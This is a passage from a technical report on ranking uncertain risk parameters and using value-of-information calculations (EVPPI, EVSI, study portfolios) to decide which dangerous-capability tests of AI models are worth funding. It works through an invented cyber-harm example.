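Taking logarithms stretches the two curves in the same way and leaves their overlap unchanged, so delta is the same in dollars and in logs. This is an advantage over Sobol indices. Delta also remains usable when parameters are dependent, but it is harder to interpret. A delta of 0.32 for H means that learning H would shift 32% of the probability in the distribution of R, on average, and it isn't obvious what that shift is worth.

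The choice of measure can change the ranking. When Francom and Nachtsheim applied Sobol indices and delta to their ten-input strength model, the Sobol indices ranked the third input second, while delta ranked the seventh input second. In the worked example, every measure that accounts for the parameters' ranges gives the same order, with H first and N last.

### Explaining a change in risk

In SaferAI's work, Murray and colleagues use Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, to explain why a risk estimate is higher with AI than without it. They start with every factor at its baseline mean, switch the factors one at a time to their means with AI, and record how much each switch changes the result. Because a factor's effect can depend on when it is switched, they average its effect over all possible orders. These averages always add up to the total change.

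Suppose AI multiplies the mean of N by 1.5 and the mean of p by 2, and leaves H unchanged. Mean R triples, from $77 million to $230 million. N adds $38 million if it changes before p, and $77 million if it changes after. Averaging the two orders attributes about $58 million of the increase to N and $96 million to p. Murray and colleagues work with logarithms, where the order doesn't matter because each factor's contribution is the logarithm of its multiplier. N then accounts for 37% of the increase in log R, and p for 63%.

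H gets no Shapley attribution, although it contributes more uncertainty than either of the others. An evaluator who used Shapley attribution to choose a study would never study H. This could easily happen in practice, because in the basic model in Anterola and colleagues' proposal, AI can change the number of attacks and their chance of success but not the harm from each successful attack. The opposite can happen when a factor accounts for most of the increase in risk but experts already know its size well.

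Analysts can also use Shapley's averaging to divide variance, so the name can be confusing. This method splits the variance from each interaction equally among the parameters involved. In the worked example, it attributes 11% of the dollar variance to N, 38% to p and 51% to H. These shares are close to the log shares and, unlike the total indices, add up to 100%.

### What SaferAI found

For each of their nine cyber scenarios, Murray and colleagues calculated Borgonovo's delta for the four main factors: the number of actors, attempts per actor, the probability of success and the damage per attack. They considered actors with no AI, with the best AI available in October 2025, and with AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. Fixing a single factor was never enough to explain the distribution of total risk, which they take as a sign that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty.

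The fact that no factor explains everything isn't enough to support that conclusion. In the worked example, no parameter comes close to explaining R by itself either, but delta is about three times as large for H as for N. To choose a study, an evaluator needs to know how much the factors differ in importance, more than whether a single one dominates. Those differences are less reliable than they look, because most of the ranges came from simulated experts, who may have been overconfident.

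In the Shapley results, a factor that accounts for most of the increase in risk in one scenario may be insignificant in another, or even reduce the risk. The only consistent result is that the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that attackers who tried more often would be more likely to attract police attention and would run short of infrastructure.

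Murray and colleagues also divided the change in the probability of success among the steps of an attack. Five steps stood out, among them gaining initial access, running malicious code and moving through the victim's network. Initial access made one of the largest positive contributions in many scenarios but a negative one in others. Some of the negative values may be artefacts of the simulated experts' narrow ranges. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a test of initial access will be as useful for one kind of attack as it was for another.

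### Using the ranking to choose tests

In the worked example, damage ranks highest for further study, and no test of an AI model measures it directly. The evaluator would do better to buy claims data from insurers or pay for detailed investigations of past incidents. Murray and colleagues suspect that better estimates of quantities may be the priority at first, since quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. But many of the tests that evaluators know how to run measure whether a model can complete some step of an attack, which helps mainly in estimating p.

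Murray and colleagues also suggest finding which parameter contributes most to the upper end of the risk estimate, which matters to anyone trying to rule out a disaster. The 95th percentile of R is $297 million. It would fall to $126 million if the evaluator learned that H was at its median, to $170 million if they learned this about p instead, and to only $261 million if they learned it about N.

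Some studies are worth buying together because the parameters they measure interact. Learning p alone would remove 13% of the dollar variance on average and learning H alone would remove 23%, but learning both would remove 76%. An evaluator who assessed the two studies separately might therefore reject both as too weak.

All these figures assume that a study determines the parameter exactly, and real studies don't. Suppose one study would halve the log standard deviation of p, from 1.0 to 0.5, and another at the same price would reduce that of H only from 1.2 to 1.1. The study of p would remove 28% of the log variance and the study of H less than 9%, even though H is the more important parameter. The evaluator therefore has to consider how much a particular study would reduce the uncertainty, as well as how much uncertainty there is.

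The ranking is also only as reliable as the ranges the experts gave. If they were overconfident about p and its log standard deviation should have been 1.5, p would account for 57% of the log variance and H for 37%. Before spending a large sum on the top-ranked parameter, the evaluator should widen the ranges she trusts least and check whether that parameter still ranks first.

### A large uncertainty that changes no decision

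A parameter can account for most of the variance in a risk estimate and still be useless to study. We can extend the worked example by adding a baseline loss, L, from attacks that don't involve the new AI model and that occur whether or not the developer releases it. L is independent of the other parameters and has a standard deviation of $500 million. The total loss is now L + R.

The standard deviation of R is about $284 million. The variances, in millions of dollars squared, are 250,000 for L and about 81,000 for R, so L's first-order index, its share of the total variance, is about 76%. H's index drops from 23% to 6%. Based on a sensitivity analysis of total loss, the budget would therefore go to L.

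But suppose the developer is deciding whether to add a safeguard that would cut R in half. The safeguard saves R/2 whatever the value of L, because L adds the same amount to the loss with or without the safeguard. A study of L would make the forecast of total loss far more precise, but it would have no value for this decision because no result would change the developer's choice.

Analysing the difference in loss between the options, instead of the total loss, would help because L cancels out. But a parameter can affect the difference without ever changing which option is better. If the safeguard cost so little that it was worth adopting at every plausible value of H, learning H would be worthless too.

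*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of this, the choice between three Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste. Each site was judged by the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising had a large first-order index at all three sites. But the same site was safest at every rate, so learning the rate could not have changed the choice.

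Their other case is a proposed flood basin on the Danube. Of the three uncertain inputs they discuss, the size of indirect flood damage was the most important. It had a first-order Sobol index of 0.34, and learning it exactly would have been worth up to €215,000. The height of the dikes had an index of 0.05, but learning it was worth only about €200. Lowering the discount rate from 2% to 1% made the basin so clearly worthwhile that the value of learning any input fell to practically zero, although the Sobol indices stayed the same.

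Straub and colleagues measured these values with the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), the expected gain from learning a parameter before deciding. They note that a parameter's first-order Sobol index equals its share of the value of perfect information when the decision is to pick a number and the loss grows with the square of the error. An engineer choosing the capacity of a drain might face a decision close to this. A developer instead chooses whether to release a model, restrict it or wait, and may have no use for a more precise estimate that leaves the best option unchanged.

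## Value of information and which answer could change the decision

The value of a study is how much it improves a decision on average, counting results that wouldn't change the decision as zero.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out how to calculate the value of information before paying for a study. The analyst lists the study's possible results, works out the best option after each one, and averages the outcomes, weighted by how likely each result is. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Ronald Howard's 1967 work for a related idea, the buying price, which is the most a decision maker should pay to resolve an uncertainty before choosing. The calculations below assume a risk-neutral decision maker, who considers a 1% chance of losing $100 million as bad as a certain loss of $1 million. In that case, the buying price equals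 the expected gain in money.

### Four quantities

Let a be an option, such as releasing the model, let θ be all the uncertain parameters, and let U(a, θ) be how well option a turns out, in dollars. Without more information, the developer picks the option with the highest expected U. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning every parameter before choosing:

EVPI = E[maxₐ U(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

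The developer sees θ before choosing in the left-hand term, but has to choose first and accept the average result in the right-hand term.

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the gain from learning only φ, which is one parameter or a group of them:

EVPPI = E[maxₐ E[U(a, θ) | φ]] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

A real study produces data, y, which are usually too few or too noisy to settle any parameter. The gain from seeing those data is the expected value of sample information (EVSI):

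EVSI = E[maxₐ E[U(a, θ) | y]] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

The expected net benefit of sampling is the expected value of the information from a study minus the study's cost. Considered on its own, a study is worth buying if this is positive.

A study of a parameter φ can't reveal more than the exact value of φ, so the expected value of the study (EVSI) is at most the expected value of knowing φ exactly (EVPPI). That is at most the expected value of knowing every uncertain parameter exactly (EVPI). *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes* (2018) therefore recommends calculating EVPPI before EVSI, because it is much easier. If EVPPI is less than the cost of a study, the study isn't worth running, whatever its design.

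### Release or restrict

Suppose the developer in the invented example can either release the model and accept the expected yearly harm, R = N × p × H, or restrict it, which avoids that harm but costs $100 million a year in lost sales and lost benefits to users. A real developer could also add a filter or release the model only to vetted users, but Raiffa and Schlaifer expected decision makers to narrow the options by intuition before calculating anything.

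The mean of R is about $77 million, so releasing is better for now. If the developer learned that R was $30 million, it would still release, so the information would save nothing. If it learned that R was $400 million, it would restrict and save $300 million. R has a 16% chance of exceeding $100 million, and the average saving in those cases is about $250 million, so EVPI is about $41 million a year. No study or set of studies can be worth more than that for this decision.

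Learning p alone gives a conditional mean for R, because N and H remain uncertain:

E[R | p] = p × E[N] × E[H] = p × $2,328 million

The developer would switch to restricting if the mean of R given p exceeded $100 million, which happens when p is above 4.3%. The average saving depends on M, the current mean of R; C, the cost of restricting; and s, the log standard deviation of the parameter the developer learns. The conditional mean is a constant times a lognormal parameter, so it is also lognormal. Its average must be M, so it equals M × e^(sZ − s²/2), where Z is a standard normal variable.

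The conditional mean exceeds C with probability Φ(d₂), where Φ(x) is the chance that Z falls below x and

d₂ = (ln(M/C) − s²/2) / s

The expected saving is the average of the conditional mean over those cases, less C times their probability. Weighting the bell curve by e^(sZ − s²/2) moves it s units to the right, so the averaging gives M × Φ(d₂ + s). With d₁ = d₂ + s, the result is

EVPPI = M × Φ(d₁) − C × Φ(d₂)

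For p, s = 1.0, d₁ = 0.236 and d₂ = −0.764, so EVPPI is 76.8 × 0.593 − 100 × 0.222, or about $23 million. If M were above C, restricting would be the better choice at the start, and we would have to subtract M − C from the formula. Setting s to 1.64, the log standard deviation of R, gives EVPI.

| What the developer learns | It restricts if | Chance of that | Average saving if it restricts | Value of learning it |
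|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, attempts per year | N is above 29.5 | 22% | $37M | $8M |
| p, probability of success | p is above 4.3% | 22% | $105M | $23M |
| H, damage per success | H is above $134M | 21% | $141M | $29M |
| All three | R is above $100M | 16% | $250M | $41M |

Each parameter has about a one-in-five chance of changing the decision, yet learning H is worth more than three times as much as learning N. Even high values of N push R only a little past the threshold, so the loss from releasing by mistake would be only slightly greater than the loss from restricting. An evaluator who considered only how likely a study was to change the decision would rate the three parameters equally. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015) make the same point about medical treatments in *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value*. They write that even when the current choice has a high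 chance of being wrong, there is little reason to agonise over it if the loss from a mistake would be small.

The values of learning each parameter alone add up to $61 million, but learning all three is worth only $41 million because two studies can prevent the same mistake. Suppose the true values are 20 attempts, a 10% chance of success and $300 million of damage, so R is $600 million. Learning either p or H alone would lead the developer to restrict, which saves $500 million, and learning the other as well saves nothing more.

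Sometimes two answers would change the decision only in combination. If p were 4% and H were $130 million, neither alone would reach its threshold, but together they would put the expected harm at $118 million. These cases matter more when the threshold is further away. If restricting cost $500 million, the values of learning each of the three quantities separately would add up to only $7 million, compared with $16 million for learning them all.

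### Studies that leave some uncertainty

Let s be the standard deviation of ln p before a study, and suppose the study measures ln p with a bell-shaped error of standard deviation τ. If τ is 1.0, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

The evaluator's updated estimate is a weighted average of her old estimate and the study's result. The result gets a weight of s²/(s² + τ²), which is close to 1 for a precise study and close to 0 for a poor one. Before the study, she expects its result to vary around her old estimate with a standard deviation of √(s² + τ²), because both p and the error are uncertain. Multiplying this by the weight gives the standard deviation of the updated log mean:

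σ = s² / √(s² + τ²)

The updated estimate can vary as much as p itself when τ is zero, but hardly moves when τ is very large. The remaining uncertainty about p doesn't depend on the result, so the conditional mean of R is still lognormal, and replacing s with σ in the EVPPI formula gives EVSI.

The study is worth about $20 million when τ is 0.5 (which gives a σ of 0.89), $14 million when τ is 1.0, and less than $7 million when τ is 2.0. A study whose error is as large as the evaluator's own uncertainty still provides over 60% of the value of knowing p exactly.

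The formula also gives the value of the two imperfect studies compared earlier. Halving the log standard deviation of p is worth about $19 million, and reducing the log standard deviation of H from 1.2 to 1.1 is worth less than $8 million.

The same calculation can show when to stop buying runs. Suppose converting the agent's score on the break-in tasks into p introduces a log error of 1.0. If the agent succeeds in about 60% of 100 runs, sampling adds a log error of 0.049/0.60, or 0.082. The total log error, τ, is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, or 1.003, so the 100 runs are worth about $14 million.

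Another 300 runs would halve the sampling error but add only about $27,000 in value. At $100 a run, they would cost $30,000, slightly more than they are worth. Halving the error in the translation from score to p, which she might do with an uplift study, would add almost $6 million.

The cost of a study includes the cost of any delay it causes. Suppose the developer keeps the model restricted during an eight-week trial. The restriction costs about $15.4 million but avoids $11.8 million in expected harm from release, so the delay adds about $3.6 million to the trial's own cost.

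Medical trials show the same diminishing returns. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, uses a standard test case, a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. A trial with 20 patients in each group would be worth about £97 per future patient, one with 150 in each group £243, and one with 2,000 £320. The limit is £329, the value of learning the treatment's effect exactly. The total value also depends on how many future patients the decision affects.

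Raiffa and Schlaifer give a rule that limits how many study designs an analyst must check. Once she has valued one study, she can rule out any addition that costs more than the expected loss from the mistakes that would remain after that study. Here the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is $41 million and the study of p is worth $19 million, so no addition to it could be worth more than about $22 million.

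### Distance from the threshold

A study is worth most when the developer is almost indifferent between its options. The figures below give the value of learning p exactly for different current means of R, with the log standard deviation of p fixed at 1.0 and the cost of restricting fixed at $100 million.

| Current mean of R | Best option now | Value of learning p |
|---|---|---|
| $10M | Release | $0.1M |
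| $25M | Release | $1.7M |
| $50M | Release | $9.5M |
| $77M | Release | $23M |
| $100M | Either | $38M |
| $200M | Restrict | $19M |
| $400M | Restrict | $6.9M |
| $1,000M | Restrict | $1.0M |

The evaluator is equally uncertain about p in every row. At $10 million, the decision would change only if p were many times higher than expected, which almost never happens. At $1,000 million, it would change only if p were many times lower. A trial that cost as much as the $1.9 million uplift study described earlier would be worth buying in the middle of the table but not at either end, even if it measured p perfectly.

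A very alarming first estimate can therefore be a reason to stop testing and restrict the model. If a cheap preliminary test moves the estimate towards the threshold, it can justify a larger test.

### Calculating the values in larger models

Most risk models have no closed form. Heath and colleagues describe the direct approach, nested Monte Carlo. An outer loop draws a value for the parameter of interest. For each value, an inner loop draws many values for all the other parameters and averages the result for each option. The program picks the option with the best average, then takes the mean of these best averages over all the outer draws.

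With 1,000 draws in each loop, the model has to run a million times. That takes seconds for a formula like N × p × H, but almost two years for a model that takes a minute per run. The analyst would have to repeat this for every parameter.

Too few inner draws also bias the estimate upwards, because choosing the option with the higher noisy average favours whichever one looks better by luck. With only one inner draw, the calculation is equivalent to deciding with every parameter known, so the estimate for N would average $41 million, the value of learning everything, instead of $8 million.

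A regression method by Mark Strong and colleagues avoids the inner loop. In the worked example, the evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. Draw perhaps 10,000 sets of N, p and H and calculate R for each, as she would for any Monte Carlo estimate of risk.
2. Plot R against p and fit a flexible curve through the cloud of points. The height of the curve at each p estimates E[R | p], because the fitting averages out the effects of N and H.
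3. For each draw, take the lower of the curve's height and the $100 million cost of restricting.
4. Average these lower losses and subtract the result from the loss under the best current option, which is $77 million for releasing.

She can repeat steps 2 to 4 for N and H without running the model again. To value two parameters together, she fits a surface instead of a curve. Heath and colleagues conclude that this regression method is the best way to calculate EVPPI efficiently. The methods they compared gave similar answers on an influenza vaccination model, so the main advantages of regression are that it is fast and requires no knowledge of the model's structure.

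*A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (2019) gives a few lines of code in the statistical language R for a version of this, but that version measures how much learning a parameter would reduce the variance of the result. To value a release decision, an evaluator has to add the comparison between options in step 3. The estimates also have sampling errors, which she can calculate with a method in *Value of Information* (2017) that simulates plausible alternatives to the fitted curve. With 10,000 draws, even the average of R has a standard error of about $2.8 million, so an estimate of the $8 million for N would be rough.

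EVSI takes more work, because the analyst has to simulate the study's data as well as the parameters, then update her beliefs on each simulated dataset. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) compares four methods that make this practical and the skills each requires. One of them, moment matching, starts from the conditional averages of an EVPPI calculation and shrinks their spread to what a study of a given size would produce. Replacing s with σ in the worked example shrinks the spread in the same way on the log scale.

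Health economists developed most of these tools because they regularly face a similar choice between funding a treatment now and paying for another trial first. Heath and colleagues report that value-of-information analysis was becoming more popular by 2015, but only slowly, because the results were hard to interpret and took a lot of computation.

There seem to be few, if any, published calculations of EVPPI or EVSI for dangerous-capability tests. Murray and colleagues recommend running the experiments with the highest value of information, but they mean those that could most change the uncertainty about the risk. By that measure, even a study of the baseline loss L could rank first.

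*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model of one kind of information that tests provide, a lower bound on how dangerous frontier systems' capabilities are. An evaluator could use such a model to predict what a test would find, but would also need the cost of each option to calculate the test's value. Developers seldom publish what it would cost them to restrict an AI model, which may be one reason these calculations are hard to find.

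### Disputed priors

Every value above depends on the evaluator's prior, and for a parameter like p that prior comes from experts who disagree. A critic might say the calculation turns guesses into dollar figures that look precise.

Raiffa and Schlaifer would answer that leaving out the prior doesn't make a decision objective, because someone still has to judge how likely the dangerous cases are and how much evidence is enough. Without a formal method, those judgements stay hidden. They complained that in practice statisticians treated the numbers .05 and .95 with the "superstitious awe" usually reserved for 13. This is a fair defence of stating a prior, but it doesn't help an evaluator choose between two priors that both seem reasonable.

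Iskandar's solution is to collect every prior compatible with the evidence, calculate the value of information under each, and report the range. In the chemotherapy example, he combines three readings of the evidence on the treatment's effect with two estimates of the baseline risk and two of mortality in hospital, and allows any weighted mixture of the 12 resulting priors. EVPI is £329 per patient under his reference prior, but it ranges from £84 to £514 across the full set. The better treatment also changes with the prior, from the new one if the analyst relies only on the trial evidence to standard care under a more conservative reading.

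Such a range can still be enough to decide whether some research is worthwhile. If research that resolved the uncertainty cost £50 per patient, it would be worthwhile under every prior, and at £800 it would be worthwhile under none. At £250 the answer depends on the prior, but an analyst who used only the reference prior would have approved the research without noticing this.

An evaluator can do the same with p. If the experts' medians for p ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, learning p would be worth $5 million at the bottom of the range and $26 million at the top. She should also check the middle, because the value peaks at $38 million when the median is about 0.026 and the two options are equally good. Iskandar found a similar peak, since none of his 12 priors gave a value above £349 by itself. If a study measured p almost exactly, it would be worth buying across the whole range at $2 million,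 but only in part of it at $20 million.

The ranges may be too narrow. If the log standard deviation of p should have been 1.5 instead of 1.0, the mean of R would be $143 million, and the developer ought to restrict the model instead of releasing it. Learning p would be worth $46 million, twice the original figure. Overconfident experts can therefore lead the developer to make the wrong choice and to undervalue the study that would correct it.

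An evaluator who reports a range still needs a rule for choosing when the priors disagree. One cautious rule is to judge each option by its worst expected result under any of the priors. Iskandar shows that information can be worth more under this rule than under any single prior. Suppose two options each gain 1 in one state of the world and lose 1 in the other, and the priors include every possible probability for the two states. Under any single prior, perfect information is worth at most 1. Under the cautious rule it is worth 2, because the worst expected result is a loss of 1 without information and a gain of 1 with it. An evaluator who adopts such a rule should say so before the results come in, because the rule can affect the budget as much as the evidence does.

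### Harm that is hard to price

Comparing R with the cost of restricting requires putting a price on the harm. This is fairly easy for stolen money, but many people would refuse to put a price on an epidemic. Health economists face the same difficulty, and they handle it by multiplying the health gained by an explicit price and subtracting the cost. Iskandar's example uses £20,000 for each year of life in good health, and anyone who objects can repeat the calculation with another figure.

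The developer also only needs to estimate the difference in value between two options, which Raiffa and Schlaifer point out is often easier than estimating the total value of either. The developer can therefore ignore any harm that is the same under both options, such as the baseline loss L.

It can then calculate how high the price of harm would have to be to change the decision. In the worked example, a price 30% above the current one would be enough. Two people whose prices are both near the current figure and differ by less than 30% may not need to resolve their disagreement. Someone who priced the harm ten times higher would restrict the model immediately and would value learning p at about $2 million, far below the original $23 million. People who disagree about the price may therefore also disagree about whether to test at all.

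Risk neutrality is harder to defend for catastrophes. If a $1 billion loss would bankrupt a company, it should not treat a 1% chance of that loss like a certain loss of $10 million. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two alternatives, the expected increase in utility and the buying price. Both require the decision maker to state how much worse large losses are than small ones. None of these measures can use an infinite average loss, which may arise when damage has a very heavy tail.

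### When the evaluator doesn't make the decision

An outside evaluator usually advises, and the developer or a regulator decides. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, describes evaluations as informing risk assessments, which then inform governance. A result can be disregarded at either stage. If there were only a 30% chance that the developer would act on a finding that warranted restriction, learning p would be worth $7 million instead of $23 million.

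The developer's incentives may matter more than its attention. Suppose it bears only a fifth of the harm but the whole cost of restricting the model. It would then restrict the model only if the expected harm exceeded $500 million, which requires p to be above 21%. The value of learning p to everyone affected would fall to about $5.6 million, because the developer would release the model in most of the cases where it ought to restrict it. The study would be worth only about $420,000 to the developer, so it would refuse to pay $1 million for it, even though the study is worth several times that to society. An outside funder or a regulator would have to buy it.

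A decision maker who is free to ignore a result can't expect to lose by seeing it, and Iskandar proves that this also holds under the cautious rule. But evidence can do harm when a policy requires the decision maker to act on it. If a developer had promised to restrict its model whenever a certain test came out positive, and the test was pure noise that came out positive half the time, running it would cost an average of $12 million a year. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* includes an example in which even real information has a negative value for this reason.

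Other people can react to the evidence too. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that when several players respond to each other, more information can leave a player worse off, unless there are limits on how the game may change. For example, a published finding that a model is good at breaking into networks would inform attackers as well as regulators. When evaluators estimate the value of such a test, they have to consider who they plan to let see the result and what each of those people is likely to do.

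## Choosing a set of measurements and deciding when to repeat them

An evaluator with a budget usually buys several studies, and the value of each depends on which others she has bought. She therefore has to look for the set S that would improve the decision most:

maximise EVSI(S), subject to cost(S) ≤ B

where B is the budget and EVSI is the expected gain from seeing the data before deciding.

### A menu of four measurements

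In the invented example, the expected yearly harm R has a mean of about $77 million. The developer will release the model unless that mean rises above $100 million, the cost of restricting the model. Suppose the evaluator has $2.5 million and can choose from four measurements.

| Measurement | Parameter | Log error | Cost | Value alone | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated proxy | p, probability of success | 1.5 | $0.2M | $9.8M | $49 |
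| Uplift trial | p, probability of success | 0.6 | $2.0M | $19.0M | $10 |
| Incident data | H, damage per success | 1.6 | $0.5M | $14.8M | $30 |
| Threat intelligence | N, attempts per year | 0.3 | $0.3M | $6.1M | $20 |

The incident data are worth more than twice as much as the threat intelligence because the evaluator starts out knowing very little about H. This holds even though the incident data are typically wrong by a factor of about five, and the threat intelligence by a factor of 1.35.

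Valuing a set takes two steps. If two studies measure the same parameter and their errors are independent, they act like a single study whose log error τ satisfies 1/τ² = 1/τ₁² + 1/τ₂². Then, because the parameters are independent, the variances of the updated log means add up:

σ² = Σ sᵢ⁴ / (sᵢ² + τᵢ²)

where sᵢ is the log standard deviation of parameter i before the studies. This σ goes into the same EVSI formula as before.

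The proxy and the trial overlap heavily. Adding the proxy to the trial reduces the log error for p only from 0.60 to 0.56, so the pair is worth $19.5 million, less than the $28.8 million sum of their separate values. The proxy is worth almost $10 million on its own but adds only half a million if the evaluator already has the trial. Studies of different parameters also overlap, but less.

There are 15 possible sets, and the budget covers 12 of them.

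| Set | Cost | Sum of separate values | Joint value | Joint value less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, incident data | $2.5M | $33.8M | $26.8M | $24.3M |
| Proxy, incident data, threat intelligence | $1.0M | $30.7M | $23.4M | $22.4M |
| Proxy, trial, threat intelligence | $2.5M | $34.9M | $22.5M | $20.0M |
| Trial, threat intelligence | $2.3M | $25.1M | $22.1M | $19.8M |
| Proxy, incident data | $0.7M | $24.6M | $20.6M | $19.9M |
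| Proxy, trial | $2.2M | $28.8M | $19.5M | $17.3M |
| Trial | $2.0M | $19.0M | $19.0M | $17.0M |
| Incident data, threat intelligence | $0.8M | $20.9M | $18.4M | $17.6M |
| Incident data | $0.5M | $14.8M | $14.8M | $14.3M |
| Proxy, threat intelligence | $0.5M | $15.9M | $14.2M | $13.7M |
| Proxy | $0.2M | $9.8M | $9.8M | $9.6M |
| Threat intelligence | $0.3M | $6.1M | $6.1M | $5.8M |

The best choice is the trial with the incident data, but neither of the obvious shortcuts leads to it. An evaluator who added up the separate values would buy the proxy, the trial and the threat intelligence. They would pay twice for information about p and leave H, the most uncertain parameter, unmeasured.

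If she bought studies in order of value per dollar, she would get everything except the trial and have $1.5 million left with nothing to spend it on. Recalculating the value of each remaining study after every purchase doesn't help, because she would still buy the proxy first and the incident data second, which leaves too little for the trial. Because the trial is expensive and can't be bought in parts, she has to compare whole sets of studies. The trial's advantage also depends on its log error being 0.6, and evaluators could easily understate that error.

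The budget limit is worth challenging, because another $300,000 would let her add the threat intelligence to the best set and raise its value by $2.3 million.

### When the whole is worth more than the parts

*The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* (1989) finds that when a decision maker chooses between sets of information sources, the value of a set generally differs, in either direction, from the sum of its sources' individual values. *Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors* (Keisler, 2005) derives conditions under which perfect information about two independent risks is worth more than the sum of the values of perfect information about each one alone.

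This is true of the menu if restricting the model costs $500 million. The trial alone would then be worth $0.8 million and the incident data alone would be worth $0.2 million, each less than its price. Together they would be worth $3.8 million and cost $2.5 million.

The best set of studies is harder to find when there are many candidates. Twenty possible studies can be combined into over a million sets, and each study can also vary in size. Conti and Claxton (2008), in *Dimensions of Design Space*, worked on a problem like this for zanamivir, an influenza drug. The candidates included a full clinical trial, a smaller trial covering only clinical outcomes, an observational study of the disease and a survey of patients' quality of life. The right sample sizes for studies designed together generally differ from those for the same studies designed separately.

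For the full trial alone, the best size was 882 patients if the health service would pay £50,000 for a year of life in good health, and 578 if it would pay £40,000. Below £30,000, no trial was worth running. Trials slightly larger or smaller than the best size had almost the same net value. Simulation noise made the estimates of net value uneven, so Conti and Claxton started their search algorithm from 1,000 random points and averaged the results.

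A better search method can't make up for poor inputs. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which an operator with a limited budget assigns language models to jobs. It concludes that the operator has more to gain from better information about the models' quality than from a more elaborate optimiser applied to the same data. A randomised audit of quality cost $2.39 on one of its datasets. The evaluator's equivalent would be a small pilot to check the log errors before she commits $2 million to a trial.

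An evaluator should also count every decision that a study could inform. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) proves that every source of information is worth more in one decision problem than in another only if the first consists of the second plus an independent problem. Data on damage from incidents, for example, might inform both a developer's release decision and an insurer's choice of premiums. An evaluator who considered only the release would undervalue the data. One who considered both decisions could ask the insurer to share the cost.

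### Buying in sequence

An evaluator can choose measurements in stages, buying a cheap screen first and paying for the trial only if its result could still change the decision.

This can justify studies that look like a waste of money. Suppose the mean of R were $25 million, restriction again cost $100 million, and everything else were unchanged. The trial would be worth $0.9 million, less than half its price. The proxy would be worth about $54,000, roughly a quarter of its price. Buying both would also lose money.

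But suppose she buys the proxy first and uses the result to decide whether to run the trial. The trial is worth its $2 million only if the proxy raises the mean of R above about $42 million, which happens 11% of the time, and otherwise she stops. On average she spends about $420,000 and gains about $730,000. *Exploring the Research Decision Space* (Griffin, Welton and Claxton, 2010) describes the same effect in medical research, where studying a parameter can have low value on its own but high value as part of a sequence of studies.

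Sequencing helps less when the decision is already close. At the original mean of $77 million, the evaluator could buy the incident data first and then decide whether to run the trial. About 80% of the time, she would still want the trial. On average, she would save $400,000 and lose about $170,000 in value from the trials she skipped, for a net gain of about $230,000.

A delay can easily cost more than that. Each extra week of restriction costs about $450,000 more than it saves in expected harm, so she should start both studies at once unless the incident data take only a few days. At the lower mean of $25 million, each week would cost over $1.4 million net. At that mean, the sequence makes sense only if the developer can release the model while testing continues, or if the screen fits into time the developer would have spent waiting anyway.

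The same logic applies within a single trial. *Expected Value of Sample Information* (Flight, Julious and colleagues, 2021) applies EVSI to group sequential clinical trials, in which researchers analyse the data at planned points and may stop early. An uplift trial could include a similar analysis halfway through, but stopping then might save less than half the money because much of the cost is fixed.

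### Proportionality and the single number

In the European Union, the principle of proportionality limits which tests regulators may require others to pay for. In the *Science* policy article *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) work out what the principle could mean for the most advanced AI models. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

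The principle has three parts. An evaluation is suitable if it consistently helps assess the risk and reaches some minimum level of effectiveness. It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective with a lower burden. It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit. Burden includes the money and staff time needed to develop and run the test, and any intrusion into the provider's business. The same test is a heavier burden for a small company.

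Mougan and colleagues represent each evaluation as a point on a graph of effectiveness against burden. An evaluation is necessary if it lies on the frontier, meaning that no less burdensome evaluation is as effective. The regulator then chooses among the necessary evaluations by weighing effectiveness against burden.

They apply this to an attacker who uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, and they compare three methods:

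- HonestCyberEval points the model to the code that contains a planted flaw. It is cheap and simple to run, but real attackers don't get such help.
- BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in and covers more stages of an attack, which makes it less likely that every model scores near zero or near the maximum. It also requires the evaluator to set up several connected systems.
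- CyberGym has a larger and more varied set of vulnerabilities, which gives stronger statistical evidence. It appears to be the most expensive.

Mougan and colleagues conclude that each method offers some evaluations on the frontier. They base this on the designs of the tests and give no figures for effectiveness or burden, so the case study illustrates the reasoning but couldn't settle a dispute between a regulator and a provider.

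A test that falls short of the frontier on its own can still belong to the best affordable set. In the invented menu, the proxy and the incident data together are worth more than the trial alone, for about a third of the price, yet the best affordable set includes the trial. A regulator buying more than one test should therefore check whether the best combination needs a test before ruling it out.

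#### One dimension or several

Mougan and colleagues argue that informational value has several dimensions, so no single metric can rank evaluations. They ask whether a test is realistic, sensitive to real changes in performance, specific to the risk in question and rigorous. When the evidence doesn't make clear how two tests differ, someone has to judge whether the difference matters. Expected value of sample information (EVSI), by contrast, expresses a test's value as a single dollar figure.

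The single figure is hard to avoid when making one decision. An evaluator choosing between a realistic test and a rigorous one at different prices has to trade these qualities off somehow, and a scorecard with four grades doesn't specify how. All four graded qualities also affect EVSI. An unrealistic or careless test has a larger log error. A test that every model passes gives the same result whatever p is, so its EVSI is zero. A test of the wrong attack step measures a different parameter.

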